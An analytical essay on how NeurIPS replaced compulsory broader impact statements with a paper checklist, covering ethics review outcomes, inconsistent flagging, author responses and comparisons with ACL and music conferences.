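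## What replaced the statement, and has it worked better?

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory broader impact section with a paper checklist, a set of questions on responsible research that every author has to answer about their own work. Ethics review, in which reviewers assess other people's work, is a separate process, though people often confuse it with this change. It began in 2020 alongside the statements and has continued alongside the checklist.

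### Why the chairs chose a checklist

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), the program chairs that year, explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. They concluded from authors' feedback on 2020 that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. Their checklist covers societal impact along with reproducibility, limitations and the treatment of human subjects. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", and in 2021 they could add a short explanation.

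The chairs built the checklist into the paper template so that authors would see it while writing and start thinking earlier than in 2020. But most people probably open a conference template after they have run most of their experiments.

To protect candid authors, the chairs also promised to tell reviewers that "no" was sometimes an acceptable answer and that they should reward authors for being open about possible harms. This addresses Hullman's worry that an honest statement could draw an ethics flag, but only if reviewers follow the advice.

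However, the new rules also meant that any discussion of impact left less space for results. The chairs added a ninth page and encouraged authors to use it for societal impact, but authors with too many experiments to fit could use it for those instead.

### The rules in 2020, 2021 and 2026

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate section | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Page limit | Outside the limit of eight pages | Within a limit of nine pages | Within a limit of nine pages |
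| Impacts to discuss | Positive and negative | Negative | Positive and negative in the template; negative, "if appropriate", on the checklist web page |
| Penalty for omission | No rejection, but accepted papers had to add the section | None for omitting the discussion, though authors had to complete the checklist | Rejection without review for a missing checklist; generally none for answering "no" or "n/a" |

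NeurIPS has two versions of the 2026 impact question. In the NeurIPS (2026) paper template, authors say whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts". On the NeurIPS checklist page, as it stood in April 2026, the question covers only negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper". In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Hullman (2024) quotes the same narrower wording from the 2023 checklist. Authors must submit the template's version without editing the questions, so its wording matters more in practice. But an author who reads the web page for guidance could reasonably leave out the benefits.

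The guidance is much fuller than in 2020. Authors should consider harms that could arise when the technology works as intended, when it gives wrong results, and when people misuse it. They should also point out any "direct path" to a harmful application. For example, someone who improves image generators might mention deepfakes, but someone with a general method for training neural networks need not. This gives theorists a usable test that they didn't have in 2020.

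The template's definition of "n/a" is less helpful, because answering "n/a" now means that the work has no societal impact, a stronger claim than the 2020 opt-out. A theorist who merely can't foresee any impact can say so only in the short justification that the template now requests.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS trial in which a language model commented on authors' checklist answers. In a survey, 35 respondents described specific changes to their submissions. Of the 52 who reported problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said the model was too strict. The trial covered all 15 questions then on the checklist, so we can learn little from it about the one on societal impact. It also could not show that the model caused the changes.

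### The Code of Ethics

The checklist also has a question on whether the research conforms to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics, which the conference adopted in 2023 after releasing a draft in 2022. In *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, Bengio, Luccioni and Raji described the code as an initial version that would change with the technology.

The Code in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) is firmest about how researchers do their work. For instance, they must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, and they should stop using datasets that the creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. On consequences, researchers mostly have to "consider" things, such as whether a system could discriminate or cause serious accidents. The Code bans a few things outright, including research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. None of its listed areas of concern is specifically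 about people losing control of AI systems.

This difference makes sense because a reviewer can check what a team paid its workers but not how much thought it gave to surveillance. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication for violating the Code.

### Ethics review from 2020 to 2026

In 2020, the year of the four rejections, the organisers forwarded only 13 papers to ethics reviewers. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%, the following year. In 2021 the organisers sought ethics reviews for every flagged paper, including those with no real chance of acceptance, because they thought all authors could learn from the feedback. The increase from 13 therefore doesn't mean that research had become more dangerous.

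The 105 ethics reviewers wrote at least 452 reviews. Their expertise did not match the flagged issues very well. Discrimination and bias came up in 34 papers, and 92 reviewers knew about it, while legal compliance came up in 28 papers, and only 13 reviewers had expertise in it. The problems were usually not serious enough to prevent publication. The chairs accepted eight papers on the condition that specific remedies were made, and all eight were eventually accepted. They rejected one paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions.

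Bengio and colleagues wanted ethics reviews to be "educational, not prohibitive". There is a good case for this, because researchers who fear rejection have a reason to hide problems, and a new process with unsettled standards would inevitably reject some papers unfairly. If the aim was to educate, the rejection of only one of 265 flagged papers doesn't mean the process failed. It is less clear how much authors learned. They replied to only 31% of the ethics reviews, although some said the feedback had helped them and made significant improvements.

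NeurIPS has kept this approach. According to the *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers*, ethics reviewers assess the risks and suggest remedies, but only the program committee decides whether to accept a paper. It may reject one for grossly violating the Code. In past cases, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. Ethics reviewers have had no power to reject papers since at least 2021, which is a weaker role than the one Littman described in 2020.

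### Did reviewers flag the right papers?

Ethics reviewers mostly see papers that someone has flagged, so ethics review depends heavily on accurate flagging. NeurIPS had a chance to test the flagging in 2021, when it sent 882 submissions to two independent committees as part of a wider experiment on the consistency of peer review.

One set of committees flagged 23 of these papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If both had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers. An overlap of three or more would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the flags did reflect something real about the papers.

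But the committees didn't flag ethical problems consistently. Of the 42 papers that at least one committee flagged for ethics review, 39 were flagged by only one. The two sets of committees agreed on 96% of all the papers, but almost entirely because most papers were flagged by neither. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only about 0.11.

Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often once they had a paper to review. From the percentages that Bengio and colleagues give for papers with two ethics reviews, both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39%, neither saw one in 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.49. The two kappas come from different pools of papers, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the larger problem seems to have been deciding which papers to send to ethics reviewers.

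Both experts therefore considered more than a third of these flags false alarms. Some reviewers had flagged papers because they didn't like them, for example because the results were badly presented. This makes it hard to interpret the lower acceptance rate for flagged papers, which was 16%, compared with 25.6% overall. The flags may have hurt those papers' chances, or reviewers may have been more inclined to flag weak papers.

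Reviewers also failed to flag some papers. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged papers on face generation and surveillance, and others that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn.

The problems continued in 2022. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) report that reviewers gave no category of concern for 115 of the 419 flagged papers in the main track. The chairs had to check these by hand and found no apparent ethical issue in 103, so about a quarter of the main-track flags were unexplained and apparently mistaken. This happened partly because the form gave reviewers no space to explain their flags. The separate datasets and benchmarks track had a better record, with ethical issues confirmed in 31 of 81 flagged papers, 25 of them serious.

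Luccioni and colleagues also say that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford said the NeurIPS process helped prompt their own ethics reviews. If those reviews happen before projects start, this influence could matter more than anything a conference does to finished papers, but Luccioni and colleagues don't give evidence of the reviews' results.

### What authors wrote once the section was optional

Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers from 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found discussions of impact in 768, or 32.9%. In 2020, when statements were required, about 90% of papers had one that was not an opt-out. Discussing impact was optional in 2021, so the drop does not show that interest collapsed. The chairs had also stopped asking authors to discuss benefits and started counting the discussion toward the page limit.

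The two counts also used different methods. In 2020 researchers could look for a section with a standard heading, but Liu and colleagues had to search whole papers for key phrases. To check for missed discussions, they read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found none. Still, a sample that small is consistent with missed discussions in up to 22% of those papers, which would bring the total close to half of all papers. On the other hand, a sentence saying that the work has no negative societal impact would count as a discussion.

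The discussions were a little shorter than the 2020 statements. Of the 231 that Liu and colleagues read closely, 36% covered benefits, even though the chairs had asked about harms. Five teams had put a remedy for some harm into practice. One of them warned about the energy needed to train large models and offered its own faster algorithm, which may well help, but which the team was also promoting in the rest of the paper.

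Authors often treated harm as something other people would cause, through malicious use, bad data or careless application. Some said their paper only had the same problems as the rest of its field. This is partly true, but if every paper in a field says it, nobody takes responsibility for them.

### Did ethics reviews change papers?

Liu and colleagues also read all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. Ethics reviewers recommended adding material in 67% of the reviews and removing some in 6%. They suggested identifying or discussing an issue (51%) more often than reducing the harm (27%).

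Some of the requests were substantial. One ethics reviewer objected to a paper's use of a withdrawn image dataset, and the authors agreed to replace it, explaining that they had used it only because an earlier paper had. This is a fairly good example of what the chairs meant by education, since the team seems to have copied the earlier paper's choice without thinking about it.

In every reply to an ethics review in the sample, authors were willing to adopt at least some of the suggestions. But the sample consists almost entirely of accepted papers, because another 215 papers with ethics reviews were rejected and not public. Authors also had a strong incentive to be agreeable while the committee was still deciding.

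Nishi and colleagues studied what happens when that incentive disappears. Only 17% of the flagged ICLR papers they traced had changed their methods or procedures. They also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made concessions to reviewers, then dropped them after rejection. The next conference's reviewers usually couldn't have known about the earlier flag.

One researcher they interviewed described peer review as "really about an editorial process". Only three of the 25 researchers they invited agreed to talk, so the interviews are more useful as illustrations than as evidence of what most authors think.

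Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. This would remove the advantage of starting over with new reviewers, but it could also burden authors with mistaken flags, which were common at NeurIPS. To reduce this risk, they propose that an independent ethics reviewer reassess the concern without showing the earlier review to the new committee.

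The 17% comes from a different conference and leaves out papers that were accepted the first time. The eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS in 2021 suggest that authors make changes when publication depends on it. Eight is a tiny number, but together with the ICLR results, these cases suggest that ethics reviews have more effect when somebody checks that authors have done what they promised.

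### Evidence from other conferences

Several other conferences have tried checklists or statements. EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing, is the most useful comparison because its peer review is handled by ACL Rolling Review, which based its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) warned authors that their checklist answers would be public if their papers were accepted.

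Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 73,922 of these answers from 3,214 papers. They report that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. "Dismissed" is a bit strong, because the question was whether the authors had discussed any risks, and someone can answer "no" and still believe that risks exist. Even so, it is a poor result for a field whose authors wrote longer statements than average at NeurIPS in 2020.

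When main-track authors answered "no" to a question and owed an explanation, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing at all. Jinnath and Zhao judged quality by word count, which is crude, since "we collected no new data" can be a good answer. They found stronger evidence of carelessness in 281 of 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), where authors contradicted themselves, for example by saying that they had used no datasets or code and then that they had documented them. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 6%, but the detailed results support 15.5%. Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form should disable questions that no longer apply, which would prevent the contradictions but would not make authors think more carefully.

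*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared optional and compulsory statements. ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, gave authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024. Authors used it in 37 of 133 papers (28%), and 29 of those discussed possible ethical implications of the work. The average statement was 169 words long, the same as at NeurIPS in 2020.

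NIME, a conference on musical interfaces, required a statement, and Barnett and colleagues found one in 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025. Most authors kept to the topics in the official guidelines, such as funding and informed consent. Those topics did not specifically include effects on society, which partly explains why most authors did not discuss them.

Barnett and colleagues urge NeurIPS to reconsider putting broader impacts in a "long and tedious checklist" that readers of the papers never see. The complaint about readers is less true than it was in 2021, when including the checklist in the published paper was optional. NeurIPS now publishes it with every accepted paper, though after the references and appendices, where few people are likely to read it. Barnett and colleagues would prefer conferences to require a separate page and show authors good examples. Their own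 evidence is mixed, since few authors wrote a statement when it was optional and most wrote a formulaic one when it was compulsory. Neither music conference combined a required page with good examples, so that approach remains untested.
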